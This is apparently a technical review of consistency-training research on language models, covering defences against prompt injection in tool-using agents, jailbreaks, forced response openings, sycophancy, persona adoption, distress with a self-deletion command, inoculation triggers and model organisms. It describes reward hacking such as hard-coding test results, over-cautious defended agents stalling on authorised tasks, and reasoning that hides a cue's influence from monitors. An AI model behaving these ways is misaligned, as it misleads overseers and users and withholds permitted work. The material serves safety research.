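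### Limits and the move to agents

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that neither method gives complete security. Attacks outside their tests might succeed, especially if the attacker can read the model's weights and compute gradients. Performance depends on the prompt pairs, which take work to build and may need changing for unfamiliar settings. They also do not know whether the defence still works after further fine-tuning, which matters to anyone who adapts an open model for a product.

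Their injection tests covered single exchanges, and they left agents to future work. An agent uses software tools over many steps and reads their output, so an injection can lead it to send data or change an account. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) trained agents to match the original model's token probabilities on both clean and injected versions of the same task. With Gemma-4-12B, attack success on AgentDojo's tool-using tasks fell from 39.5% to 1.0%. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell only from 84.5% to 83.5%. Chen and colleagues' preference method gave similar protection but lowered that share to 77.3%. All of these attacks were fixed in advance.

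Dhouib and colleagues also found a problem that the single-exchange tests could not reveal. Agents trained with earlier defences sometimes stopped when a tool's output contained a legitimate instruction. In one task, the user had authorised a password change and told the agent to complete it alone. The original model retrieved the verification code and changed the password, but the defended model asked the user for the code. Dhouib and colleagues therefore generated tasks that require the agent to follow legitimate instructions in tool output. These instructions appear in both versions of each prompt, and only the injected text differs.

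## Matching attention and MLP states across six kinds of failure

In June 2026, Gautam and colleagues extended the comparison of output matching and activation matching to four more kinds of failure and two more internal targets: attention patterns and MLP states.

### Two new internal targets

Each layer's attention part contains several heads. For each token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the earlier ones, and these weights decide how much information it takes from each. Attention matching (AttCT) treats them as a probability distribution. It compares the clean distribution $P$ with the wrapped distribution $Q$ using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and averages the result over heads, shared tokens and layers:

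$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

Suppose a head gives two words of the question weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the clean prompt. On the wrapped prompt, half its attention goes to the cue, which leaves 0.3 and 0.2 for the two words. The KL divergence of $Q$ from $P$ is infinite because the clean prompt gives the cue no weight. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.22 nats and cannot exceed $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. Gautam and colleagues tried seven loss functions and chose Jensen–Shannon because it stayed small and trained smoothly. This example counts attention to the cue, but it is unclear from their formula whether the loss does too.

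MLP matching (MLPCT) uses the long hidden vector that an MLP computes before compressing its result and adding it to the residual stream. With $h$ for the clean vector and $\tilde h$ for the wrapped one, the loss averages the cosine distance

$$1-\frac{\tilde h\cdot h}{\|\tilde h\|\,\|h\|}$$

which is zero when the vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. For the clean vector (1.0, 0.5) and the wrapped vector (1.6, −0.3), it is about 0.20. Doubling the wrapped vector would not change this, but would raise the squared distance from 1.0 to 6.05. On Gemma 3 4B, MLP matching reduced the biased reasoning rate by 87% with cosine distance and by 69% with squared distance.

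Both methods get their clean reference by switching off the trained adapter. The adapter adds $BA$, the product of two much smaller matrices, to a weight matrix $W$ in the model. The original $W$ processes the clean prompt as the teacher, and $W+BA$ processes the wrapped prompt as the student. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, so the teacher stays fixed. The adapters are only in the attention layers, so MLP matching can succeed only if attention learns to give the frozen MLPs nearly the same inputs with and without the cue.

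### Sycophancy and jailbreaks

| Failure | Source of the clean target | Models | Most effective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The question without the user's suggestion | Gemma 3 4B and 27B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and 8B | Activation and attention matching |
| Jailbreaks | The bare request | The same five | Attention matching, but unevenly |
| Harmful personas | The question without facts about the person | A 27-billion-parameter Gemma | Output matching |
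| Forced openings | The request with no opening supplied | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B | Output matching |
| Distress | The task before any rejection | Gemma 3 27B | Output matching |
| Learned trigger | The question without the trigger | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and 32B | Output matching, the only one tested |

For sycophancy, Gautam and colleagues trained each model on 4,000 prompts. The next table gives the biased reasoning rate after training divided by the rate before training, averaged over the five models.

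| Method | Held-out questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Output matching | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Activation matching | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| MLP matching | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Attention matching | 0.02 | 0.09 |

All three internal methods removed most of the bias, and MMLU accuracy stayed within 2 points of its starting value. Output matching barely changed the MMLU rate on Gemma 3 4B, which was 52.0% before training and 52.4% after. Irpan and colleagues had found it about as effective as activation matching on the same model, so the poor result is probably due to how it was trained. Gautam and colleagues' runs may have used too few updates or too low a learning rate, which makes the table weak evidence of how well output matching can work.

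No method did well on a set of opinion questions from Anthropic, where 50% would mean no sycophancy. The untrained models agreed with the user 90% of the time on average, and the trained ones 78% to 84%. Output matching had the lowest average only because Gemma 3 27B fell from 92% to 46%. The other four models still agreed at least 82% of the time.

Attention matching roughly halved the jailbreak success rate on ClearHarm for both Gemma models, from 51% to 23% and from 49% to 24%. But for Qwen3 4B, the rate rose from 6% to 27%. Only 65 of 400 candidate requests had passed the filter for that model, because it already refused nearly everything. Output matching and MLP matching hardly changed the five-model average. The activation-matching result is unclear because one table gives an average attack success rate of 36%, but according to another table's caption, the team did not test the method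 on jailbreaks.

### Personas built from harmless facts

If a prompt lists enough innocuous facts about a notorious person, such as a birthplace, hobbies and diet, the model may start answering as that person without being asked to. Gautam and colleagues took 200 training pairs from facts about Hitler and tested 24 harmful and 20 benign personas. The paper names the model as Gemma 3 27B in the main text and Gemma 2 27B in the appendix.

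The table gives results with 32 facts in the prompt. A judge model scored how acceptable the answers to two moral questions were, from 0 to 100.

| Training | Harmful persona adopted | Score, harmful personas | Score, benign personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 11 | 90 |
| Output matching | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| Activation matching | 39% | 69 | 96 |
| Attention matching | 49% | 49 | 98 |
| MLP matching | 0% | 100 | 60 |

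Output matching did just as well when the training facts were about Gandhi, so the result does not depend on the person. However, the training questions came from a pool of 19 that included all four test questions. Most of the personas in the test were new, but output matching trains the model on answers to questions from this pool, so its perfect score may partly reflect memorised answers.

MLP matching scored exactly 60 for every benign persona and 100 for every harmful one. Scores this uniform suggest stock replies or a scoring fault, so they are weak evidence that the method makes a model less helpful when given harmless biographical context.

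### Forced openings and the empty internal loss

Some interfaces let a user write the first words of the model's response. An attacker can supply an opening that sounds compliant, and the model may continue it. Here the cue is in the response, after the whole prompt.

This placement defeats the internal losses, because no prompt token can attend to an opening that comes after it. If the prompt has $L$ tokens, then before training

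$$h_{\theta_0,t,l}(w)=h_{\theta_0,t,l}(c)\qquad\text{for every } t\le L$$

The squared distance over the shared tokens is therefore zero, and so is its gradient, $2\,(\partial h_\theta/\partial\theta)^{\top}(h_\theta-h_{\theta_0})$. The attention weights and MLP states at those positions also match. Even a completely vulnerable model already has the lowest possible loss, so training does not correct it. Activation matching still worked in Shah and colleagues' experiments when the reasoning was replaced, but the prompt itself contained a jailbreak in those experiments.

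Gautam and colleagues applied output matching at the positions inside the forced opening. They took the original model's probabilities for the first response token on the clean prompt and trained the model to give the same probabilities at every position in the opening. If the model would normally start a refusal with "I", it learns to break off the opening and refuse. They also added a small loss on refusals from a public dataset, so the training targets were not all self-generated.

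The table shows how many percentage points the opening added to the rate of compliance, measured on 50 harmful requests.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 36.0 |
| Activation matching | 50.0 | 80.0 |
| Attention matching | 46.0 | 36.0 |
| Output matching | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MLP and output matching combined | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The paper's summary table lists 0.0% for MLP matching, but that figure comes from the combined run. The jump to 80.0 on Gemma is also puzzling, because a loss with no gradient cannot change a model that much. The run may have matched some positions inside the opening, which would give the loss a gradient, but those positions would have no proper clean counterpart.

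Gautam and colleagues report no over-refusal test after this training, so the models may simply have become more likely to refuse any request. Llama's MMLU accuracy fell from 59.4% to 58.6% with output matching, so it lost little general knowledge.

### Distress after repeated rejection

Gemma models produce increasingly distressed text when a user keeps rejecting their answers. Gautam and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B a task and replied to each answer with a neutral rejection, such as "I don't think that's right, try again", for up to 20 turns. Gemini scored each response for frustration from 0 to 10. In a separate test, the system prompt also offered a command the model could use to delete itself.

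Neil Shah's *Gemma Gets Help* describes attempts to solve the problem without training. Rewriting the model's earlier responses to sound calm helped, but high frustration returned within five to seven turns. Rejections worded in an encouraging way cut use of the command about fourfold on maths puzzles, but the runs that reached turn 20 ended with more frustration than after neutral rejections.

For output matching, the researchers took 1,868 conversations that had produced frustrated responses and paired them with calm answers to the original task. Gemma wrote these answers before any rejection, but Gemini rewrote some of them for tone. According to Shah, this was a light edit, used when a fresh answer was unsuitable. It is hard to say how much the edited answers contributed without a count of them or a run that excluded them.

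The table gives percentages for open-ended tasks and then for maths puzzles. High distress means a score of at least 5 at turn 20.

| Training | High distress | Used the deletion command |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4 / 89.3 | 42 / 47 |
| Ordinary instructions | 78.4 / 46.7 | 18 / 9 |
| Output matching | 0.0 / 0.0 | 2 / 0 |
| Activation matching | 89.6 / 86.7 | 45 / 39 |
| Attention matching | 84.8 / 90.7 | 37 / 43 |
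| MLP matching | 88.8 / 94.7 | 32 / 36 |

Output matching nearly eliminated both high distress and self-deletion. The internal methods made high distress more common in five of the six comparisons. Five of the six self-deletion rates for these methods are lower than before training in the table by Gautam and colleagues, although they write that the methods matched or exceeded the original rate.

The position of the cue again helps explain the failure. The task comes first in the conversation, so later rejections cannot affect its activations, and a loss over the task alone would provide no training signal. The researchers therefore extended the loss to the latest answer and rejection, a median of 612 tokens. But the clean prompt contains neither, so most of those tokens had no natural counterpart to match.

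Output matching avoids this problem by specifying the response, but it also trains the model to keep its first answer. That is reasonable when the rejections contain no information. A useful further test would check whether the model still corrects a real mistake when a user points it out.

### A trigger left by earlier training

Fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful data, such as reckless sports advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. Inoculation prompting reduces this by adding to the training examples a system prompt that openly describes the bad behaviour. The model then tends to associate the behaviour with the prompt and to behave well without it, but the prompt becomes a trigger for the bad behaviour.

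In *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*, Gautam and Shah used output matching to remove this trigger. They sampled 200 responses from each inoculated model without the system prompt, then trained the model to give the same responses with the prompt restored. In models trained on the sports data, the trigger had produced misaligned answers 28.9% to 40.4% of the time. One pass of output matching cut these rates by 96% to 100%. Training on 200 ordinary instruction examples removed only part of the effect, so extra training alone does not explain the result.

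The repair also worked on wordings the models had not seen in this training. Paraphrases of the trigger and indirect versions produced misaligned answers at most 4% of the time across the sports, medical and financial datasets. A system prompt calling the model malicious and evil still produced them about 11% to 17% of the time. But before any of this fine-tuning, the models gave misaligned answers 60.1% of the time under that prompt, so most of this remaining weakness probably did not come from inoculation.

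A commenter on the post worried that the training might teach models to ignore any system prompt, whatever it contains. Every training pair rewards a response that disregards the system prompt, so this is a serious concern for developers who use system prompts to configure their products. Testing the models on unusual but harmless system instructions would show whether it has happened.

### Choosing between internal and output targets

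In a blog post about the paper, Gautam, Shah and colleagues recommend internal targets when a wrapper causes the failure and each wrapped token has a clean counterpart. They recommend output matching when the failure develops over a whole response or conversation.

The second half of this rule has strong support from forced openings, where the internal loss is empty by construction, and good support from the distress experiment. The first half is less certain. It fits the sycophancy results, but output matching seems to have been undertrained there. It does not fit the persona results well. In that experiment the facts came before the question, so the question's tokens were available for matching, yet output matching still did best. The internal methods had access to that cue, so something else must explain their weaker results.

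### Training on one failure and testing on another

Gautam and colleagues also tested whether training Gemma 3 27B against one failure would help with others. Output matching on jailbreaks reduced the sycophancy rate to 42% of its original value and lowered mean frustration on maths puzzles from 4.50 to 0.81. MLP matching on sycophancy reduced the effect of forced openings from 52 to 34 points but raised mean frustration to 5.91.

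They suggest that transfer helps when two failures need the same correction, such as resisting a confident but misleading context. The jailbreak run fits this explanation poorly, because it improved other behaviours while attack success on ClearHarm, its own target, went from 49% to 51%. It also reduced sycophancy more than output matching on sycophancy data, which left 66% of the original rate on this model. Some of the transfer may therefore come from fine-tuning in general. Ordinary instruction training reduced frustration on the puzzles from 4.50 to 3.20, and the main transfer comparison does not include it as a control.

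The paper's main example of harmful transfer is probably a labelling error. In its transfer table, ClearHarm attack success rises from 49% to 87% after output matching on distress. The appendix and Shah both report these figures as refusal rates, which would mean the model became much safer. Instruction training raised the refusal rate to 65%, so more than half of the improvement seems specific to output matching. The internal methods trained on distress did make the model less safe, lowering refusals to between 34% and 39%.

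Persona facts are a better example of harmful transfer. After output matching on distress, the score for acceptable answers rose from 52.6 to 62.5 when the facts came before the question, but fell from 77.8 to 48.0 when they came after it. The researchers think the model had learned to cooperate calmly and treated the later facts as an instruction to play a role. Shah reported no significant change when the facts came after the question, so this result needs to be replicated.

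### One internal pathway and a different output direction

To see how the methods change a model, Gautam and colleagues compared Gemma 3 4B with its trained versions on 300 sycophancy prompts. For each method, they averaged the difference between the trained and original activations at the last prompt token and called this average the method's direction.

The three internal methods had similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.75 in the attention output of layer 13 and 0.79 in its MLP output. A value of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. Output matching's similarity to the internal methods was near zero at that layer and between −0.22 and −0.45 in the MLP output of layer 28. Ordinary instruction training did not produce the direction the internal methods shared.

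The researchers then tested whether the residual stream carries these changes to the answer. They added each method's direction to an early layer of the original model, which shifted its preference between the correct and suggested options. When they subtracted the resulting change from the residual stream at a later layer, the effect almost disappeared for all four methods. All four therefore act through the residual stream, although output matching's correction differs from the others.

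In another test, copying one residual-stream activation at layer 26 from the activation-matched model into the original model recovered 78% of the accuracy gain on prompts where activation matching had corrected a sycophantic answer. Copying activations from the output-matched model had little effect.

This last difference may have a simpler cause. If these were the same runs as in the sycophancy results, output matching had barely reduced sycophancy on Gemma 3 4B, so the model's activations would contain little of the correction to copy. The direction may also have differed because the model had not learned the task. Irpan and colleagues' earlier loss measurements on this model do suggest that output matching works differently even when it succeeds, but a direct comparison needs runs that reduce sycophancy equally.

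If the two kinds of target produce different corrections, combining them might help. Gautam and colleagues tested combinations on sycophancy, but they paired only internal methods, which already make similar changes. Neither alternating the two methods nor using one after the other consistently improved on the better method alone. They did not test whether output matching and an internal method would complement each other.

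### Output and hidden-state losses on reworded prompts

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared extra losses on outputs and hidden states for a related problem, models answering differently when a prompt is reworded. They trained four small Llama and Qwen models on 48 datasets, using labelled answers rather than self-generated ones, and tested them on 11 datasets from unfamiliar tasks. The output loss made the model's output probabilities more similar across wordings. The hidden-state loss made hidden states more similar for rewordings of the same example and less similar for different examples.

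Neither loss reliably beat simply training on several wordings of each task. The hidden-state loss strongly separated examples at the answer tokens, where training had applied it, but gave little or no advantage at the last prompt token, where the model begins its answer. On the training tasks, the output loss made the Llama models' predictions more consistent than any other method did, but on unfamiliar tasks it left Llama 3.2 1B less consistent than any other training on several wordings did. Sadrieh and Štefánik did not tune every loss setting for each model, and their rewordings contained no misleading cue, so the results do not directly rank output matching against activation matching. They do show that a falling consistency loss, whether on outputs or hidden states, is poor evidence that a model will be consistent on new tasks.

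## Models whose own answers are already misaligned

Most of the experiments so far started from models that behaved well on the clean prompt. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, instead trained open models to misbehave, which they often did even on the clean prompt. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including output matching and activation matching, and measured whether the misbehaviour became more or less common. The International Conference on Machine Learning lists their 2026 paper under an earlier title, *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment*.

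### Four faults in 108 models

A model organism is a model deliberately trained to show a known fault. Africa and Mani made 108 of them. For each of four faults, they trained five smaller models (7 to 20 billion parameters) five times each and two 70-billion-parameter models once each.

- Reward hacking means getting a high score without properly doing the task. The researchers fine-tuned models on about 1,000 examples of it, then gave them 24 tasks with a way to cheat, such as hard-coding the results of a program's tests or choosing a lenient grader.
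- Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows training on narrowly harmful data, in this case 3,000 financial questions answered with subtly risky advice. The test used 56 open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world.
- A spurious correlation is a misleading pattern in the training data. The models saw restaurant reviews in which any mention of "ambiance" went with a positive rating, and the test used 4,279 reviews that break this pattern.
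- For sycophancy, the models trained on about 20 problems about greatest common divisors, in which the user gave a correct answer and the model confirmed it. In the test, the user's answer was wrong.

The researchers then applied consistency training on new prompts. Five of the seven methods, which Africa and Mani call label-generation methods, don't use pairs of clean and wrapped prompts. The model writes answers, the method selects or revises them, and the model trains on the result. For example, one method keeps the answer with the highest average token probability under the model, and another prompts the model to improve its own draft.

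The reported total of 602 runs includes 80 for output matching and activation matching together. The results tables show 80 for each, so the total should be 682.

The effects varied so much that averages could be misleading. One label-generation method lowered reward hacking by 27.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 28.6. Africa and Mani therefore counted the share of runs in which the fault became less common, which should be about half if a method has no systematic effect. They made 28 such comparisons and required a p-value below 0.00179 so that chance results would rarely count as significant.

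This measure has two weaknesses. It counts a run with no change as a failure to improve, which matters for a model that already agrees with nearly every wrong answer and can hardly get worse. It also treats runs as independent, but the 20 runs behind each result for output matching and activation matching probably come from four models with five random seeds each. If the direction of the effect depends mainly on the model, 20 runs give little more information than four, and four models would all move in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

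### Results for output matching and activation matching

The table shows the average rate of each fault across the smaller models before consistency training. For each matching method, it also gives the number of runs out of 20 in which the fault became less common, and the average change in percentage points.

| Fault | Rate before | Activation matching | Output matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | 20 runs, −55.2 | 19 runs, −48.5 |
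| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | 19 runs, −17.2 | 19 runs, −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | 6 runs, +9.5 | 14 runs, −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | 2 runs, +18.8 | 7 runs, +10.0 |

Both methods greatly reduced reward hacking and nearly eliminated emergent misalignment, and all four results were statistically significant. Sycophancy increased on average with both methods, but the increase was significant only with activation matching. With output matching, the runs split 7 to 13, which could easily happen by chance (p = 0.26).

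Some of the improvement may come from damage to the models. Models averaged 28.2% on MMLU after activation matching and 25.7% after output matching, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while models trained with the label-generation methods averaged about 52%. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test where guessing should also give about 25%, the activation-matching and output-matching models scored 5.0% and 1.5%, so they must often have failed to give a valid answer. A model this damaged is unlikely to carry out a clever exploit. The sycophancy scores may also be less reliable, because the judge could only label a response as agreeing with the user or correcting the user, even if the response was garbled and did neither.

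It is unclear how severe the damage is because the capability tables conflict. The same 482 label-generation runs average about 52% on MMLU when grouped by method, but about 33% when grouped by model. Still, no earlier experiment with these two methods on sycophancy left models near chance on MMLU, so the large drops in reward hacking need confirmation on models that retain their capabilities.

The output-matching runs may also have used a different method from the one Chua and colleagues introduced. Africa and Mani describe the original method in their main text, but the loss in their appendix compares the model's token predictions over the suffix that the two prompts share. The appendix version doesn't train on a written response, and only the prediction at the last position of the suffix affects how the answer begins.

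### Why sycophancy rose here and fell in Gemma and Gemini

Irpan and colleagues found that both matching methods made Gemma and Gemini less sycophantic. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models. Gemma and Gemini usually answered the clean prompts without sycophancy, so training taught them to do the same when a prompt invited it. The model organisms were already sycophantic before training, often even on the clean prompts.

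This can explain why the fault would persist, but a rise requires something more. Let $f_c$ be the rate of the fault on clean prompts and $f_w$ the rate on wrapped prompts. The loss in output matching is lowest when the two responses have the same distribution, so complete training would change the rate on wrapped prompts by

$$\Delta=f_c-f_w$$

If a model shows the fault 78% of the time on both clean and wrapped prompts, training leaves the rate at 78%. The rate rises to 88% only if the clean answers contain the fault 88% of the time, more often than the wrapped ones.

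That is hard to reconcile with Africa and Mani's example of a sycophancy pair. The clean prompt asks the model for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. In the wrapped prompt, the user claims the answer is 14 and asks whether this is right. The clean prompt contains no claim, so the model has nothing to agree with. If it worked out the answer there, training it to do the same on the wrapped prompt should have reduced sycophancy.

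The clean answers could still contain the fault if the model had learned to approve habitually. Africa and Mani describe its sycophantic responses as following a "rigid template of validation and praise", and a model trained for ten epochs on 20 such examples might use this template even when the user had claimed nothing. Counting how many clean targets contain it would test their explanation. If few do, the rise may have more to do with the damage to the models than with inherited faults.

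The financial-advice data may have given the models safer targets. The researchers induced the fault using only wrapped prompts, each with an added sentence in which the user welcomed significant risks. The models may have learned to connect risky advice partly with that sentence, which would have made their answers to the clean questions less risky. This could explain safer financial advice, but the test for emergent misalignment asked about other subjects and did not include the sentence.

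The inoculated models that Gautam and Shah repaired almost never misbehaved without the trigger, so they are a clearer case of a fault that depends on the prompt. Output matching worked on them whether or not the clean answers were filtered, and a filter for misaligned answers would have had little to remove.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Africa and Mani also compared Llama 3.1 8B, a base model that predicts text, with the Instruct version, which Meta trained further to act as an assistant. They used only the five label-generation methods, so the comparison does not directly test output matching or activation matching. The main text also mentions the 70-billion-parameter versions, but the appendix gives figures only for the smaller pair. The table shows the average change in points over 25 runs.

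| Fault | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +19.8 | −0.2 |
| Reward hacking | −16.0 | −14.9 |
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +1.8 |
| Emergent misalignment | −2.6 | −0.3 |

They conclude that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common part of assistant training, strongly protects a model from becoming more sycophantic. They warn that a base model given consistency training before this stage would lack that protection.

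Their other results make the conclusion doubtful. Across the five smaller models, the label-generation methods raised sycophancy by an average of 4.2 points. The Llama base model's rise of 19.8 points accounts for nearly all of this, and the average rise for the three models outside the comparison was only about half a point. Two of these three, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B v0.3, are also base models. If the lack of assistant training caused the rise, they should have become more sycophantic too. Something particular to Llama 3.1 8B is at least as likely a cause, such as a lower starting rate that left more room for an increase.

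### Training on the model's most likely answer

To test whether the selection step matters, Africa and Mani tried plain self-training. The model wrote one answer to each prompt by greedy decoding and then trained on that answer, with no scoring, revision or filtering. They ran this on four models, with five seeds for each fault, and compared it with the five label-generation methods.

| Fault | Runs that improved | Average change |
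|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 14 of 20 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 16 of 20 | −0.8 |
| Spurious correlation | 8 of 20 | +1.2 |
| Sycophancy | 6 of 20 | −0.7 |

Plain self-training did not increase sycophancy on average, but four of the five label-generation methods raised it by 4.2 to 7.8 points. Africa and Mani take this as evidence that selecting or refining answers causes the increase, while training on self-generated text is enough to suppress reward hacking.

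The evidence about sycophancy is weak. Sycophancy fell in only 30% of the self-training runs, slightly more than the 24% for self-refinement, which had the largest average increase. When the researchers matched runs by model and seed, only one of the five methods raised sycophancy significantly more than self-training did (p = 0.042), and that difference would not be significant after correcting for five comparisons. Most of the other methods sampled answers at random, so they differed from self-training in how answers were generated as well as how they were selected.

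The result for greedy answers is surprising because if a model agrees with a particular wrong claim 78% of the time, training on its greedy response should push that rate towards 100%. One possible explanation is that many of the organisms were already close to 100%. Another is that the training prompts, like the prompts that induced the fault, contained only correct claims, so agreement was the right answer.

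### Answers from the original model and from a larger one

In another test on the reward-hacking version of Llama 3.1 8B, Africa and Mani replaced a quarter or half of the self-generated target answers with answers from another model. One source was the original 8B model, which they call the Instruct version in the main text and the base version in the appendix. The other was the stronger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The table gives the change in reward hacking in points, averaged over the five label-generation methods.

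| Answers replaced | With the 8B model's | With the 70B model's |
|---|---|---|
| None | −19.5 | −24.9 |
| 25% | −27.8 | −11.7 |
| 50% | −39.0 | −2.4 |

Answers from the 8B model made the training more effective, but answers from the 70B model almost cancelled its benefit. The first row has no replaced answers, so its two figures should differ only by random variation. Their 5.4-point gap gives a rough idea of how noisy the test is, and most of the other differences are larger.

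The appendix gives a starting reward hacking rate of 22.78%, which could not have fallen by 39 points. Elsewhere, Africa and Mani report a rate of about 76% for this model before consistency training, which fits the results better. The 22.78% may be the share of responses without reward hacking, which would make the starting rate 77.22%.

A simple calculation shows how different the two sources were. Suppose training on a mixture of answers produces a matching mixture of behaviour. Let $r_0$ be the final rate of reward hacking with only self-generated answers, $s$ the rate that the other model's answers would produce alone, and $q$ the share replaced. Then

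$$r=(1-q)\,r_0+q\,s$$

With a starting value of 76%, the 8B model's results imply that $s$ is about 23% or 18%, depending on the row. That is plausible for a model never trained in reward hacking. For the 70B model, the same calculation gives 104% and 96%. Nearly all of its answers would have to teach reward hacking, which seems very unlikely for an ordinary assistant.

The 70B model's answers may have come from a version that was itself trained to reward hack. Africa and Mani call the 8B source "original" but not the 70B one, and they had made model organisms from both. Reading a sample of the 70B model's answers would settle this. If the answers were sound, the style mismatch that Africa and Mani suggest becomes a more likely explanation. Chen and colleagues reported something similar when GPT-5's answers protected a Llama model from prompt injection less well than the Llama model's own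 answers did.

Africa and Mani suggest that when label quality is uncertain, a weaker model may be a better source than a stronger one. A test of one fault in one model can't support a claim that general. The 8B answers may have helped because they predated the fault, regardless of their lower quality. If so, the result supports keeping some older answers as an anchor, because the model's fresh answers carried the fault.

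### Does distribution shift explain the effects?

Africa and Mani first considered selection as the cause. Suppose a method writes $k$ answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that an answer with score $s$ shows the fault. The selected answer $Y^*$ then shows it with probability

$$\Pr(Y^*\text{ is faulty})=\mathbb{E}\big[\eta(\max(S_1,\ldots,S_k))\big]$$

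Selecting higher-scoring answers amplifies a fault if those answers have it more often, and suppresses it if they have it less often. In most of the cases examined, the score made little difference. In one, the rate of reward hacking varied only between 47% and 56% across groups of answers with different scores. Training on a single unselected answer reduced reward hacking in Llama 3.1 8B by 14.6 to 22.0 points, more than training on one chosen from 16 did.

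They therefore propose that the main cause is distribution shift, meaning that the training answers as a whole differ from the model's usual ones. Write $P_\theta$ for the faulty model's usual answers and $Q$ for the answers used in training. Their measure is

$$D=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

The divergence is a reasonable place to look for an explanation, but it measures only how far the answers are from the model's usual ones, not whether they are better or worse. It therefore cannot explain why reward hacking fell and sycophancy rose. Africa and Mani also do not test whether a fault changes more when $D$ is larger. The 70B answers probably differed more from the 8B model's usual answers than the 8B model's own answers did, yet using more of the 70B answers changed reward hacking less.

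The idea also does not easily explain the results with unselected answers. If a model trains on ordinary samples of its own responses to the same prompts, both $D$ and the average first update are zero. The samples in this experiment were not quite ordinary, because the methods favoured more likely tokens and cut responses off at 256 tokens. Reward hacking learned from 1,000 examples may also be so fragile that almost any further fine-tuning weakens it. Training the organisms on unrelated instruction data, as Gautam and Shah did with their inoculated models, would have tested this.

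Africa and Mani add that sycophancy may resist training because it is a coherent strategy, while reward hacking consists of many narrow tricks. As evidence, they found that answers from the 8B and 70B models differed about ten times as much on reward-hacking prompts as on sycophancy prompts. However, this compares two models, while the theory is about how much one model's behaviour changes with its prompt.

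In 10 runs of the label-generation methods on 70-billion-parameter models, emergent misalignment fell every time, but reward hacking never fell and rose by 23.0 points on average. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models hack more coherently, which would make the behavior harder to disrupt. They used only one seed per model and call the results exploratory. They also did not test either matching method at this size.

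### Filtering the clean answers

The obvious remedy is to remove faulty answers before training, as Irpan and colleagues did with their jailbreak filter. Generating targets during training does not avoid the problem, because Han and colleagues also assume that the model behaves correctly on the clean prompt.

A filter works least well on the models that need it most. If a share $f$ of the clean answers is faulty, and the filter misses a share $m$ of those but keeps every good answer, the faulty share of what remains is

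$$\frac{fm}{fm+(1-f)}$$

If the filter catches 90% of faulty answers, only about 0.5% of the remaining targets are faulty for a model with a 5% fault rate. For a model with a 78% fault rate, about 26% of the remaining targets are faulty, and the filter removes 70% of the data.

The filter also needs a standard of correctness, which consistency training was supposed to make unnecessary. A short program can check greatest common divisors, but for financial advice someone has to decide how much risk is too much, and that decision can go out of date like any other guideline. The developer still avoids writing the answers, but has to judge them.

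Using a general-purpose model to choose which answers to train on may not be enough to reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani sampled several answers to each prompt and trained on the one scored highest by a separate reward model, which had been trained to predict which answers people prefer. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, though the average increase was just 1.5 points. Another of their methods kept an answer only if the model gave an equivalent one when asked to reason aloud or to reply in a structured format. This raised sycophancy by 4.2 points, presumably because a sycophantic model can agree with the user in every format.

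Africa and Mani recommend correcting sycophancy by other means before consistency training, then testing the model for new problems, which could catch faults that nobody targeted. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. The score measures harmful compliance, as the caption in their appendix correctly describes it, although a passage beside it treats higher scores as safer. The models became slightly more willing or able to help with harmful requests, even in many runs that reduced the fault under study.

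## Matching the rate of a behaviour instead of the whole response

The clean prompt contains no cue, so responses to it never mention one. Imran and colleagues object that a model trained to copy these responses may learn to stop mentioning a cue that still sways its answer, which they call obfuscation. This matters to any person or model that reads the reasoning for signs of bias. If the model writes in its reasoning that the user's argument for option B seems convincing, the reader knows to treat the answer with care, but if it presents the same argument as its own analysis, the reader has little evidence of the bias.

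Han and colleagues print a response that Qwen3-8B gave after output matching. The prompt was an economics question with the words "THE ANSWER IS C" added, and the model reasoned its way to C, which was wrong, without mentioning the suggestion. A single response can't show that training caused this omission, since the original model may not have mentioned the suggestion either. GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely mentioned such suggestions even before training.

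### How the output loss discourages mentions

Let $m$ be the share of wrapped-prompt responses that mention the cue. For clean-prompt responses, this share is zero. The divergence that output matching minimises is at least as large as the divergence between these two shares, so

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid w)\big)\;\ge\;-\ln(1-m)$$

If a model mentions the cue 60% of the time, the right-hand side is 0.92 nats, and it is zero only if the model never mentions the cue. This is true regardless of how much the cue affects the answer.

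A perfectly trained model would neither follow the cue nor mention it, which would mislead nobody. Obfuscation occurs when training removes mentions of the cue more thoroughly, or in more situations, than it removes the cue's influence. Han and colleagues' on-policy method should also discourage mentions, because its frozen copy of the model is given only the clean prompt and so will assign a low probability to any sentence about the cue.

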